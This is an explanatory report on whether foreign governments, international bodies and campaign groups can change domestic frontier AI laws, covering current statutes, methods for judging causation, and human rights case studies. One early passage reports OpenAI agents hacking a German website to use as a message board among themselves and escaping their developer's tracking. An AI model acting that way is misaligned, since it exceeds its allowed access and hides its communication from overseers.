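# Can International Pressure Change Domestic Laws on Frontier AI?

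## Who applies pressure, and which laws it is aimed at

International pressure on domestic law is deliberate action by outsiders (foreign governments, international bodies, or cross-border campaign groups) to change a country's laws. Political scientists have studied it for decades in human rights and environmental politics. Since 2023, some outsiders have also tried to influence the regulation of frontier AI models, and by late 2026 several legislatures had passed statutes for them to defend or attack.

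A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. "General-purpose" means that it is trained on a very broad body of data and used for many different tasks, from drafting letters to finding flaws in software. Because "most capable" is too vague for a law, most legislators have set a threshold based on the amount of computing used in training. California's threshold is 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The EU's threshold for its heaviest duties is ten times lower. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the research group Epoch AI knew of three models above California's threshold in May 2026 and about fifteen more between the two thresholds. Developers seldom publish how much computing they use, so the true numbers are probably higher.

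The harms at issue are very large. California law defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Helping someone make a biological weapon would qualify, as would a cyberattack that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight.

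Few countries are home to firms that can build frontier AI models. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026) describes these models as concentrated in a few mostly American firms. CERRE is a Brussels research centre that had support or input from Amazon and Microsoft for the project. The report groups the UK, Canada, Japan, Singapore and others as "middle powers", which face concentrated and largely foreign private power. China has developers such as DeepSeek, but CERRE regards them as effectively subordinate to state objectives. Foreigners who want to change a Chinese developer's behaviour therefore have to influence the Chinese state.

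Two events in 2026 show why this arrangement bothers other governments. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) reports that in May, OpenAI agents hacked into a German website and turned it into a message board for one another, and that the public heard of it only in September. OpenAI, which is based in California, had lost track of the agents. Then on 12 June, without foreign customers having a vote in the decision, the US government issued an export control directive that, according to CSIS, blocked access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, for people who are not US citizens.

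### The laws

By December 2026 at least five jurisdictions had enacted a frontier AI law, a binding rule that imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models because of the severe harms those models could cause. Only three of the five were in force. Under Article 113 of the EU AI Act, the chapter on general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to fine their providers since 2 August 2026. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, the effective date given in Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government briefing for exporters.

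New York and Illinois have enacted laws that do not yet bind anyone. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*) in March 2026, but developers have no obligations under it until 1 January 2027 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect the same day, and its main duties begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) highlight its annual independent audit as going beyond what the other two states require.

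| Law | Dates | Main duties on frontier developers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, chapter on general-purpose models | Enacted June 2024; duties since 2 August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 | Above 10²⁵ operations, or if the European AI Office designates the model: evaluate it, assess and reduce risks, report incidents, keep it secure | CSIS |
| California SB 53 | Signed 29 September 2025; in force since 1 January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days | AGORA; Davis Wright Tremaine |
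| South Korea, AI Basic Act | In force since 22 January 2026; most fines on hold for at least a year | Above 10²⁶ operations, if the system meets further criteria: identify, assess and reduce risks. Large foreign firms with no Korean office: appoint a representative | International Trade Administration |
| New York, RAISE Act | Signed December 2025; amended March 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours; file a disclosure statement with the state | New York State Senate; CSIS |
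| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | Publish a safety framework; pay for a yearly independent audit; make disclosures to the state | Davis Wright Tremaine; Levi and colleagues |

A safety framework is a developer's written plan for finding, measuring and reducing severe risks from its models. In the EU, a voluntary Code of Practice adds detail to the broad wording of the AI Act, and providers can follow it to show that they comply.

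The United States has no comprehensive federal statute on frontier AI. As of 4 December 2026, three proposals were under consideration, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026): the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Leaving those state laws in place is a change from the Great American AI Act, a June draft that raised the prospect of federal preemption, in which federal rules displace state ones. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* treats preemption as one of the draft's most sensitive points.

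Meanwhile, the White House has acted without a statute. CSIS lists agreements that let a federal centre test five developers' models before release, and Hashim and colleagues report that frontier developers have until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. A president can drop these arrangements as quickly as he made them, so foreign governments have a reason to lobby the White House as well as Congress.

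More legislation may be on the way. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write that it is unclear what the new Democratic majorities in Congress will do about AI, and that the states may move faster. In California, a report commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom proposes emergency shutdown orders and a power to cap the use of AI to build more powerful AI. Newsom's elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work on these proposals with legislators from January, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *Policy can still work on short timelines*.

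China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, are binding and strictly limit what public chatbots may tell users. They don't target the most capable models for their potential to cause mass harm, so they fall outside the definition of a frontier AI law. Under Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025, the government must produce a national strategy and companies are expected to cooperate, but there are no fines for those that refuse. Canada's 2022 AI bill died when Parliament's session ended in January 2025. CERRE finds that middle powers generally prefer international harmonisation and "soft law", which is guidance without legal penalties.

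### The outsiders and their tools

Among outsiders, governments have the most to offer or withhold because they control tariffs and access to their markets. A government does not always have a single position. The Trump administration has spent much of its second term trying to stop American states from regulating AI, and in December 2025 it created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. This resembles international pressure in most respects, but the White House is not foreign to California, so this report counts it as a domestic cause.

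International bodies have less leverage. The UN General Assembly can make recommendations and convene governments, but it cannot legislate for member states. In August 2025 it set up a scientific panel on AI and a yearly intergovernmental dialogue. The AI summits that began in Britain in 2023 cannot make laws either. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, twenty companies signed voluntary safety commitments. The hosts of the next two summits, in Paris and in India, dropped the word "safety" from the title, which CSIS interprets as part of a wider turn towards investment and adoption.

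Campaign groups and individual experts work across borders more easily than officials do. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, publicly supported SB 1047, a stricter Californian bill of 2024. After it failed, he chaired the group that drafted the risk-reduction part of the EU's Code of Practice. CSIS found that many of the same civil society organisations worked on both the Code and American state bills, and that some had the same philanthropic funders. It is often hard to say whether such a group is foreign to a given legislature.

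OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta gave their views on nearly every text that CSIS compared. They were local employers in Sacramento but foreign firms in Brussels.

The gentlest way for outsiders to apply pressure is persuasion, through evidence, expert advice or technical standards that a legislature can borrow. California's SB 53 leaves room for this kind of influence. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's main definitions, taking international standards into account. A foreign standards body could therefore, in principle, change the law's reach without speaking to any legislators.

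"Naming and shaming" is public criticism of a government by outsiders who want it to change course. In AI, much of this criticism targets companies instead. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, grades developers in its AI Safety Index. In 2025, it found that only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. A poor grade may embarrass a firm without persuading legislators to act.

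Laws can also spread by example. Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, and a foreign parliament could copy it too. Copying is a borderline case of pressure, because a legislature may borrow a text that nobody abroad was promoting. Foreign events can also influence a law when there is no text to copy. CSIS thinks New York's drafters probably extended an early version of the RAISE Act to "distilled" models, small ones trained on the outputs of larger ones, because of DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. That would be foreign influence but not pressure, because as far as anyone knows, DeepSeek wanted nothing from New York's government.

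The remaining tools depend on economic weight, and campaign groups have nothing comparable. A government can make entry to its market conditional on its own rules, as South Korea does when it requires large foreign providers to appoint a local representative. The International Trade Administration now advises American firms to include AI governance in their plans for entering Korea. Firms that already comply abroad may then object less to a similar law at home, or even prefer one. A government can also threaten penalties. The United States usually does this under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs and other penalties against foreign practices that the government judges unfair.

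### What pressure can change

A law has a life before and after the vote, and outsiders can try to alter it at any point. In order, these are the outcomes that can change:

1. Whether anyone introduces a bill. The SAFE AI Act had not got this far in early December 2026: its sponsors had published only a discussion draft.
2. What the text contains. The first version of the RAISE Act made outside evaluation of models compulsory. After fierce opposition, the signed version did not.
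3. Whether the bill becomes law. California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have obliged developers to be able to shut a model down, and Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.
4. When the duties begin. Illinois lawmakers moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028 while the bill was in progress, the Daily Herald reported, and in the final Act the later date applies to the framework and audit duties.
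5. Whether officials enforce it. South Korea's science ministry has put off investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious social harm such as loss of life.

It is tempting to stop counting at the vote, because that is the part newspapers cover. New York shows why this is a mistake. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amendment of March 2026 reduced those figures to $1 million and $3 million and put enforcement off until January 2027, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* sets out. In September 2026, fifteen months after the legislature's vote, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model that Irwin describes as much harder to monitor than its predecessors. New York's celebrated statute placed no duty on the company for that release. (California's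 did.)

Delay can be legitimate, and Morrison Foerster points out that it gives developers time to work out their obligations. But models change a great deal in eighteen months. Hashim and colleagues make the same criticism of the SAFE AI Act, the bill they otherwise rate the strongest, because most of its measures would not take effect until eighteen months after enactment.

Some of the pressure is for stricter laws and some is for looser ones. The EU's Code of Practice drew both kinds. Bengio argued for compulsory outside evaluation because companies should not "grade their own homework", while industry replied that this went beyond the AI Act. The final Code keeps the requirement with two exceptions, one for models similar to others already judged safe and one for providers that cannot find a qualified evaluator. Governments also press for looser laws. The AI Omnibus, the first amendment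 to the AI Act, came into force on 27 July 2026 after more than a year of American complaints about EU digital rules.

It is also not always obvious whether a change strengthens or weakens a law. New York's amendment cut the fines by 90%, but it also added loss of control over a model to the risks that developers must manage and gave rule-making power to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Developers and safety campaigners could both have seen gains in it.

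## How to tell whether outside pressure caused a change in the law

The AI Omnibus followed repeated American complaints. Events would have happened in that order whether the complaints caused the amendment or European governments listened to European firms that wanted it for their own reasons.

Timing is weak evidence because pressure and legal change can share a cause. In AI, an obvious shared cause is industry lobbying. A developer that dislikes a foreign law can ask its own government to complain about it and, in the same week, ask the foreign legislators for a delay. If the legislators agree, the government's complaint may have contributed nothing. The release of a new model can likewise lead to both pressure and stricter rules. When a release frightens people, foreign governments call for action while local legislators are already drafting. Elections can also be a shared cause. A country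 that has just elected a government hostile to regulation is likely to loosen its AI law whatever outsiders do, and outsiders who know this will choose that moment to ask for looser rules.

Timing is more useful for ruling out explanations than for confirming them. A demand a foreign government first made in June can't have caused a clause legislators published in March. Foreign pressure could still have caused the clause, though, because a government may give way to a threat it expects but has not yet received.

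### Outsiders choose their targets

The share of known cases in which a government changed a law after another government pressed it to do so is a misleading measure of how well pressure works, because governments don't choose their targets at random. This success rate will overstate the effect of pressure if they mostly press governments that were about to change the law anyway, and understate it if they mostly press the most resistant ones. Statisticians call this distortion a selection effect. It arises whenever the way cases enter a sample is related to their outcomes.

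Historians who study sanctions miss cases in which the threat alone was enough. Sanctions cost money to both the country that imposes them and the target, so a government that would rather concede than suffer them will usually concede when threatened, and the sanction is never imposed. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, found that only five of the 116 cases in the standard dataset of the time ended at the threat stage. He instead examined 195 episodes in which the United States had threatened or imposed economic penalties over trade, labour standards or the environment. Targets made significant concessions in 66.7% of the episodes where the penalty was threatened but never imposed, and in 41.7% of those where it was imposed. Counting only imposed penalties would therefore give a success rate of 42%, compared with 59% for all 195 episodes.

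The trade cases in this collection fell under Section 301. Targets made significant concessions in 56% of the 71 cases that stopped at a threat and in 33% of the 15 that led to penalties. With so few cases in the second group, the difference narrowly missed statistical significance even by a lenient test. Drezner also concedes that there may be a bias in the opposite direction, because governments may keep quiet when they expect a threat to fail, which would remove failures from the record.

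A bigger problem for judging cause is that the Section 301 data record a significant concession whenever the target changed its law as Washington wanted and implemented the change, even if its government had wanted the reform all along. Some unknown part of that 56% would therefore have happened without any threat.

Human rights groups such as Amnesty International also scrutinise some states more than others (Azedi, 2025, *Selective attention?*). According to *When the targets are members and donors* (2019), criticism by the UN's committee on torture is associated with media coverage of human rights in the country under review, and with that country's trade and foreign investment. So a country that attracts a lot of criticism may already differ from its neighbours in ways that could affect its laws.

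In AI, the cases researchers miss are probably those where the pressure was private. If a minister drops a bill after a call from a foreign embassy, researchers have no statute to study, and the foreign government may never have made a public demand.

### What each research design can show

When there are many countries to compare, political scientists usually use a panel regression. For each country and year, they record whether the country had passed the law. They then estimate how the chance of passing it varies with a measure of foreign exposure, meaning how strongly events abroad affect the country, while holding constant other factors they can measure, such as national wealth.

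Findings about foreign influence depend largely on how researchers measure a country's exposure to it. In *The Global Diffusion of Law*, Simmons, Lloyd and Steward (2018) studied why states made human trafficking a crime, and gave a neighbour's law more weight if more roads crossed the shared border. Simmons reports that neighbours' laws, weighted this way, consistently predicted whether a state would follow. The proposed reason is that a ban in one country may divert traffickers into the next. This is a convincing account of foreign influence, but it doesn't require anyone to apply pressure. Results can also depend on which outcome researchers choose. *National Human Trafficking Initiatives* separated prosecution from prevention and victim protection, and found prosecution policy relatively insensitive to a country's global ties.

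A panel regression typically fails when an unmeasured cause drives both a country's exposure to outside pressure and its laws. Researchers can subtract whatever affected every country in a given year, such as the shock of an alarming new AI model, but this also subtracts any pressure that outsiders applied to every country at once. The method can hardly be used for frontier AI laws because there are only five jurisdictions to compare, and three of them are American states.

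Comparing the texts of statutes looks more promising, because copying leaves traces in the wording. *Text as Policy* (Linder, Desmarais and colleagues, 2018) compares about 500,000 American state bills using an algorithm that biologists use to match genetic sequences. The algorithm adds points for words that match in the same order and deducts points for gaps and mismatches, so it can pair two bills even if their section numbers differ. Routine legal phrases can inflate the scores of otherwise unrelated bills, so the team adjusted for them. The resulting score measures how similar two policies are but doesn't show why they are similar.

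Two legislatures may produce similar bills because both worked from the same template, even if neither looked at the other's bill. Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, compared 1,804 American AI bills with three such templates: one reportedly developed by the software company Workday, one published by a civil rights group, and one from the American Legislative Exchange Council, which writes model laws for state legislators. The number of matches also depends on the threshold researchers choose. Pham and colleagues called a bill highly similar if at least ten sentences of the template reappeared in it with an 80% match or better. That threshold excluded a Connecticut bill that journalists had linked to Workday and included an Oklahoma bill they had missed. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026) shows wording from one template in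 the school guidance of both West Virginia and Utah, but warns that its counts of shared phrases do not indicate who influenced whom.

Shared definitions are especially weak evidence of outside pressure, because legislators everywhere tend to borrow them. *Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation* examined more than 600 state AI bills and found that copying across state lines was rare and occurred mostly in definitions. Almada (2025) notes in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* that the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system draws on one from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. A country whose definition matches the EU's may therefore have borrowed from the OECD instead. Commentators sometimes describe South Korea's AI law as influenced by the EU, but Almada thought the claim needed empirical evidence that did not yet exist.

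The usual mistake in comparing texts is to treat a common source as influence, or influence as pressure. Text comparison is also nearly useless for detecting pressure to loosen a law. If a foreign government wins a delay, only a date changes, and if it gets a clause deleted, no wording is left to compare.

Survey experiments deal with the problem of timing because the researchers decide at random who hears the foreign criticism. In *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, Tingley and Tomz asked Americans to imagine that the United States had joined the Paris climate agreement and promised to cut its carbon emissions by 25%. They randomly varied whether the country kept its promise, whether foreign countries criticised it, which countries did so, and how the US government replied. They then asked whether people approved of the government's actions. Criticism changed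 opinion in some conditions but not in others, and because people were assigned at random, the criticism must have caused the difference.

Tingley and Tomz's survey measured approval of a government's conduct in an invented scenario, in one country. It doesn't show that pressure would change a law. Real voters may never hear what a foreign minister said about their AI law, and legislators may not care what voters think of it.

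### Process tracing as a calculation

Process tracing suits frontier AI better than the other designs because it needs only one case. The researcher lists rival explanations of that case, collects documents, interviews and dates, and checks how well each explanation accounts for them. The method typically fails when the researcher gathers evidence that fits a favourite explanation without checking whether it fits the rivals just as well.

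Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, guard against this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. For two rival explanations it reads:

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of each piece of evidence**

The prior odds are the probability of one explanation divided by the probability of the other, as the researcher judged them before looking at the evidence. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is the probability of finding it if the first explanation is true, divided by the probability of finding it if the second is true. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the posterior odds, which are the odds after seeing the evidence.

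In an invented case, a country passes a frontier AI law that requires outside audits, and a foreign government threatens tariffs unless the country drops the audit requirement. The country then delays the whole law by a year but keeps the audits. To judge whether the threat caused the delay, we have to compare that explanation with an alternative. Fairfield and Charman insist that the alternative be specific, because "something else caused it" is too vague for anyone to say what evidence it would produce. Here the alternative is that local firms were not ready and the government would have given them another year even without the threat.

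With no reason to favour either explanation, the prior odds are 1 to 1. There are two pieces of evidence:

| Evidence | Probability if the threat caused the delay | Probability if it did not | Likelihood ratio | Odds so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials cite the threat | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| The audit requirement survives untouched | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.53 |

The 0.6 is this high because officials who gave in to local firms have a motive to blame a foreigner. Their statement is therefore only slightly more likely if it is true than if it is false. This is why Fairfield and Charman treat the evidence as "this source said X" and never as X itself. The survival of the audits is evidence against foreign pressure, because a government yielding to the threat would probably have changed the one provision that the foreign state had attacked.

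The final odds are about 0.53 to 1, a probability of 0.53 ÷ 1.53, or about 35%. The threat started at 50% and is now the less likely explanation, even though officials named it as the cause.

Multiplying the ratios like this assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent under each explanation, so that knowing officials cited the threat does not change how likely the audits were to survive. The assumption fails badly when several sources repeat the same fact. Suppose three newspapers quote the same official, and a researcher enters the quotation three times. The odds rise to 0.95, a probability of 49%, although nobody has learned anything new. If pieces of evidence are connected, the researcher must either judge each one given those already counted or merge them. Fairfield and Charman merged similar accounts of the same reform from a former president of Chile and one of his finance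 officials, since the two had presumably talked.

Changing one judgement about the officials' motives can also reverse the conclusion. Suppose that voters in this country despise leaders who give in to foreign pressure. Officials would then be unlikely to cite the threat unless it had caused the change, and the 0.6 might fall to 0.2. With everything else unchanged, the odds become 1.6 and the probability 62%.

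How strongly evidence supports an explanation depends on which alternative it is compared with. In 2005 Chile's right-wing opposition accepted the repeal of a tax subsidy that mainly benefited the rich. Fairfield argues that it did so because the president had publicly challenged it over inequality during an election campaign, which made resistance politically damaging. Informants from the governing coalition told her that the coalition had considered repeal in several earlier reforms but gave up each time because the right resisted. Fairfield and Charman judged this evidence 1,000 times likelier under her explanation than under the alternative that Chile's consensual party system was responsible, because the party system had not changed in the meantime. They judged it only about twice as likely under her explanation as under another alternative, that the right's wealthy supporters now had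 less money at stake. Similarly, if a government refuses for years to delay its AI law and then delays it after a threat, its long-standing domestic politics can't explain the change, but a domestic shift that happened around the same time still could.

Fairfield and Charman admit that nobody can assign these probabilities precisely. The method also requires explanations that exclude one another, but in practice a threat and a local lobby may both have mattered. A researcher can add intermediate options, such as "both, but mostly the lobby", but must then guess more numbers. The full analysis of the Chilean case was longer than the article in which Fairfield had covered that case and three others. The method is most useful for finding where people disagree. Bennett (2022), in *A Seminal Achievement*, repeats a colleague's remark that it makes explicit the judgements researchers had to make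 anyway.

### Four questions for each AI case

Few of the AI cases from 2023 to 2026 have good enough evidence to justify using numbers, but an analyst can apply the same reasoning in words by asking four questions.

1. What did the outsider demand? The demand needs a date and a specific object. "Less regulation" fits almost any later change and so is weak evidence of having caused one.
2. What changed? The answer may be a clause, a fine, a starting date or the level of enforcement. The closer the match with the demand, the harder it is to explain the change without it.
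3. Who at home wanted the same thing? Local firms, a new government or a divided ruling party supply the rival explanations.
4. What would probably have happened anyway? Earlier drafts help, and so does the behaviour of places under less foreign pressure. New York and Illinois both postponed duties under their own frontier AI laws, apparently without any foreign threat, so a postponement elsewhere is not surprising enough to prove that one worked.

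## How campaigners use allies abroad to press their own government (the boomerang pattern)

Campaigners whose government ignores them sometimes ask foreigners to press it. The political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink called this the boomerang pattern in *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), their study of campaigns on human rights, the environment and violence against women. Unlike a trade threat or an ordinary diplomatic complaint, this pressure begins with people inside the target country.

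### The route abroad and back

The pattern begins when a group wants its government to change something, but the courts won't hear the case, parliament is closed or powerless, or ministers take no notice. The group sends its evidence to allies abroad, usually a non-governmental organisation (NGO) working on the same problem. The NGO has no power over the government either, so it looks for someone who does, such as a state that supplies aid, a bank that lends money or an international body whose approval the government wants. That ally makes demands of the government, and the pressure returns to the country where the campaign started. E-International Relations' *From Transnational to Transcalar* describes the flow as local, then international, then local again.

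To show that a boomerang changed a law, a researcher needs evidence of every step. A foreign government that objects to a law for its own reasons is not part of a boomerang, and neither is a foreign NGO that lobbies the legislature directly.

Keck and Sikkink describe four tactics. Information politics means quickly getting reliable facts, often victims' testimony, to people who can use them. Symbolic politics means using an event or an image to make a distant problem vivid, as Argentine mothers did when they wore white headscarves to demand news of their missing children. Leverage politics means persuading a more powerful actor to step in. The leverage may be material, such as aid or loans, or moral, when a government fears embarrassment. Accountability politics means holding a government to its own promises. In 1975 the Soviet Union signed the Helsinki Accords, including their human rights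 clauses, and within a year dissidents in Moscow formed a group to report breaches.

Keck and Sikkink found that these campaigns did best against bodily harm to vulnerable people, especially when a short, clear causal chain leads to someone responsible, and against the denial of legal equality. The network of campaigners has to be dense, with many groups in regular contact, some of them in the target country. The target also has to be vulnerable, meaning that it needs something outsiders can withhold or cares about its standing among states it wants to belong with.

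They also separate five levels of success: putting an issue on the agenda, changing what governments say, changing procedures, changing policy and changing behaviour. A campaign can succeed at the first three without changing any law.

### From one boomerang to a spiral

Sikkink returned to the subject with Thomas Risse and Stephen Ropp in *The Power of Human Rights* (1999). Their "spiral model" links several boomerangs in a sequence of five phases:

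1. Repression. The government abuses people, and the opposition is too weak to attract help.
2. Denial. Foreigners take up the case, and the government replies that its internal affairs are none of their business.
3. Tactical concessions. To get aid flowing again, the government frees some prisoners or admits an inspector.
4. Prescriptive status. The government ratifies treaties, changes its laws and stops disputing the standard.
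5. Rule-consistent behaviour. Officials follow the new rules as a matter of habit.

The third phase matters most. Even if a government makes its concessions cynically, domestic groups use the extra room to organise. Once officials start defending their record, they also find it harder to claim that nobody may ask about it.

*The Persistent Power of Human Rights* (2013), by the same three scholars, revised the model. Many governments had adopted good laws but gone no further, and the United States, supposedly a settled case, had tortured detainees after 2001. The first version had also assumed that a government could end abuses if it chose to, but some states barely control their territory or police. In the revised version, compliance is more likely when a state is democratic, controls its territory, makes the relevant decisions centrally, and is vulnerable to material or social pressure from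 outside.

### Argentina under the junta

The Argentine armed forces took power in March 1976 and began abducting people they considered subversive. Officials denied holding them. Relatives petitioned the courts to make the state produce the missing, but judges turned almost all of them away, so this domestic channel was blocked.

Relatives and exiles took their evidence abroad. Amnesty International sent a mission to Argentina in November 1976 and published its findings in March 1977. The United States was the ally with leverage. President Carter cut military aid in 1977, Congress banned it from the autumn of 1978, and the administration held up export credits for a hydroelectric project. In September 1978 Vice-President Mondale met the junta's leader, General Videla, in Rome. According to Keck and Sikkink, Videla agreed to admit the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, and the United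 States released the credits. The commission arrived a year later and took more than 5,000 complaints.

There is a strong case that outside pressure caused the inspection. The demand was specific, the junta knew the consequences of refusing, and it had no reason of its own to invite investigators.

The reason disappearances fell sharply from 1978 is less clear. An official inquiry later documented 8,960 of them, most from the first two years of military rule. By 1978 the armed forces had already killed many of the people they were hunting, which may explain the fall. Sikkink argues that the junta was divided and that foreign pressure strengthened the officers around Videla against others who wanted to continue the disappearances. Both explanations could be partly true.

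While the junta ruled, the law got worse for its victims. In September 1979, the month of the inspection, the junta enacted a statute that let courts declare the disappeared dead, and in 1983 it granted itself an amnesty. An elected Congress repealed the amnesty that December. The junta's defeat in the Falklands War and its wrecking of the economy had done more to end military rule than any campaign abroad.

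### Polonoroeste

Polonoroeste was a project to pave 1,500 km of road and settle farmers in north-western Brazil. Cultural Survival's *World Bank Holds Funds for Development Project in Brazil* puts its cost at $1.6 billion. The World Bank approved funding for the first phase in 1981 on the understanding that Brazil would also protect forests and indigenous reserves. Contractors finished the paving within three years, but nearly everything else lagged behind. The area's population rose from about 620,000 in 1982 to 1.6 million in 1988, and malaria killed thousands. As of late 1983, squatters, loggers and others had recently invaded at least 15 of the 37 reserves.

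Brazil was still under military rule when José Lutzenberger, a Brazilian environmentalist, denounced the World Bank project in a documentary series. Screenings abroad led to an invitation to testify in the US Congress. Critics inside the Bank also struggled to be heard. Its technical experts had doubted from the start that Brazilian agencies could carry out the plan, but project managers had kept most of their warnings from the board. A few staff members began secretly passing information to American NGOs, and night after night they smuggled one NGO leader past the security guards to read the files.

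The NGOs had leverage because Congress had to approve American contributions to the Bank. Thirty-one environmental and human rights organisations wrote to the Bank's president in October 1984 and received a curt reply months later, according to a campaigner's 1985 account in the magazine Multinational Monitor. By the time Senator Robert Kasten and several of the groups met the Bank's president, it had stopped paying out the loans. Cultural Survival describes this as the first time the Bank had halted payments over environmental damage and threats to indigenous people.

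Events that the campaign did not cause also helped it. The Bank had just replaced the managers responsible for the project, and the new ones had no stake in defending it. Their review, begun in November 1984, documented the project's failures in detail. Brazil's first civilian government in two decades took office in March 1985 and could treat the halt as a judgment on the military government it replaced. It's hard to say how much the NGOs added, although they sent their letter before the review team set out.

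Payments resumed in August 1985, after Brazil had produced a plan and removed settlers from one reserve. The World Bank later listed changes in the region that included an end to official advertising for migrants and to new roads without a satisfactory environmental impact statement, and the creation of state environmental and forestry agencies in Rondônia. But the Bank's evaluators found that conditions in late 1989 were not very different from those in late 1984, with loggers, prospectors and settlers still invading the reserves.

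The campaign had a more lasting effect on the Bank. In 1987, partly in response to it, the Bank created a large environmental department and wrote protections for forests and indigenous people into its procedures. The US Treasury wanted Congress to approve more capital for the Bank and knew that angry environmentalists were an obstacle.

### What happens across many countries

Two famous cases cannot show how often such pressure works, because scholars seldom write about campaigns that attracted little attention. Several studies have therefore looked for a pattern across many governments.

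*Sticks and Stones* (2008) followed 145 countries from 1975 to 2000. For each year, its author, Hafner-Burton, recorded how many of three sources had publicly criticised a country: Amnesty International, the news magazines *Newsweek* and *The Economist*, and the UN Commission on Human Rights. She then looked at the government's conduct a year later on two scales. One runs from 0 to 8 and covers political terror (killings, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment). The other runs from 0 to 6 and covers abuses of political rights, in law as well as in practice.

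Terror was slightly higher in countries that Amnesty had criticised more, but moving from the least to the most criticised country would add only about 0.1 points on the eight-point scale in the following year. Torture and disappearances became somewhat more common after broad criticism. Abuses of political rights tended to decline, but in the main models the change was too small to distinguish from chance. The decline was clearer three and five years later, and in a model that allowed for how critics choose their targets, though there too it was only on the edge of significance.

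Hafner-Burton offers two reasons for the contrast. A leader may be able to pass an election law but unable to control the police, or may make the easy reform and use violence to cancel it out. In Nigeria in the 1990s, General Abacha held local elections after foreign criticism while his forces terrorised citizens to keep them from the polls. This matters for AI statutes because governments seem readiest to concede changes on paper.

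One of Hafner-Burton's results contradicts Keck and Sikkink fairly directly. If accountability politics works, democracies and governments that have signed human rights treaties should respond better to criticism. Neither group did, and treaty members often did worse on political rights. Hafner-Burton is careful about cause, since shamed governments might have behaved even worse without the criticism.

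Murdie and Davis (2012), in *Shaming and Blaming*, asked when criticism by human rights organisations improves human rights. Their dataset covered criticism by more than 400 organisations, drawn from Reuters reports coded by who did what to whom. The sample was about 130 states between 1992 and 2004, or roughly 1,300 country-years, according to their summary of the study, OpenGlobalRights' *Shaming and blaming*. Criticism by these organisations alone made no difference. Rights improved when it coincided with many rights groups inside the country or, more importantly, with pressure from other states, intergovernmental bodies or individuals abroad. The effect was strongest when both were present.

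This supports the part of the boomerang pattern that depends on a powerful ally. It gives less support to the part that depends on domestic groups, because OpenGlobalRights reports a substantial chance of improvement under heavy outside attention even where no such group was present. A selection effect may also inflate this result, since foreign governments choose when to join in.

Evidence from Latin America is more favourable to criticism on its own. In *Shame on You* (2008), Franklin analysed 873 protests and other challenges to seven Latin American governments between 1981 and 1995, and found that governments used less repression after human rights criticism. This may be because the United States had a good deal to give these countries or withhold from them. Snyder (2019) judges the overall evidence on shaming to be mixed, with causal relationships that are hard to sort out, and criticism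 can also provoke a backlash. None of these studies measured whether a particular bill passed.

### The AI campaigns of 2023 to 2026

Many groups campaign on frontier AI across borders. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter in March 2023 asking developers to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. PauseAI began in the Netherlands the same year and organises protests through national chapters. ControlAI, based in London, lobbies parliamentarians individually, and by December 2025 more than 100 in Britain had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful systems. The Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. More than 200 prominent people signed it, asking governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never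 be allowed to do.

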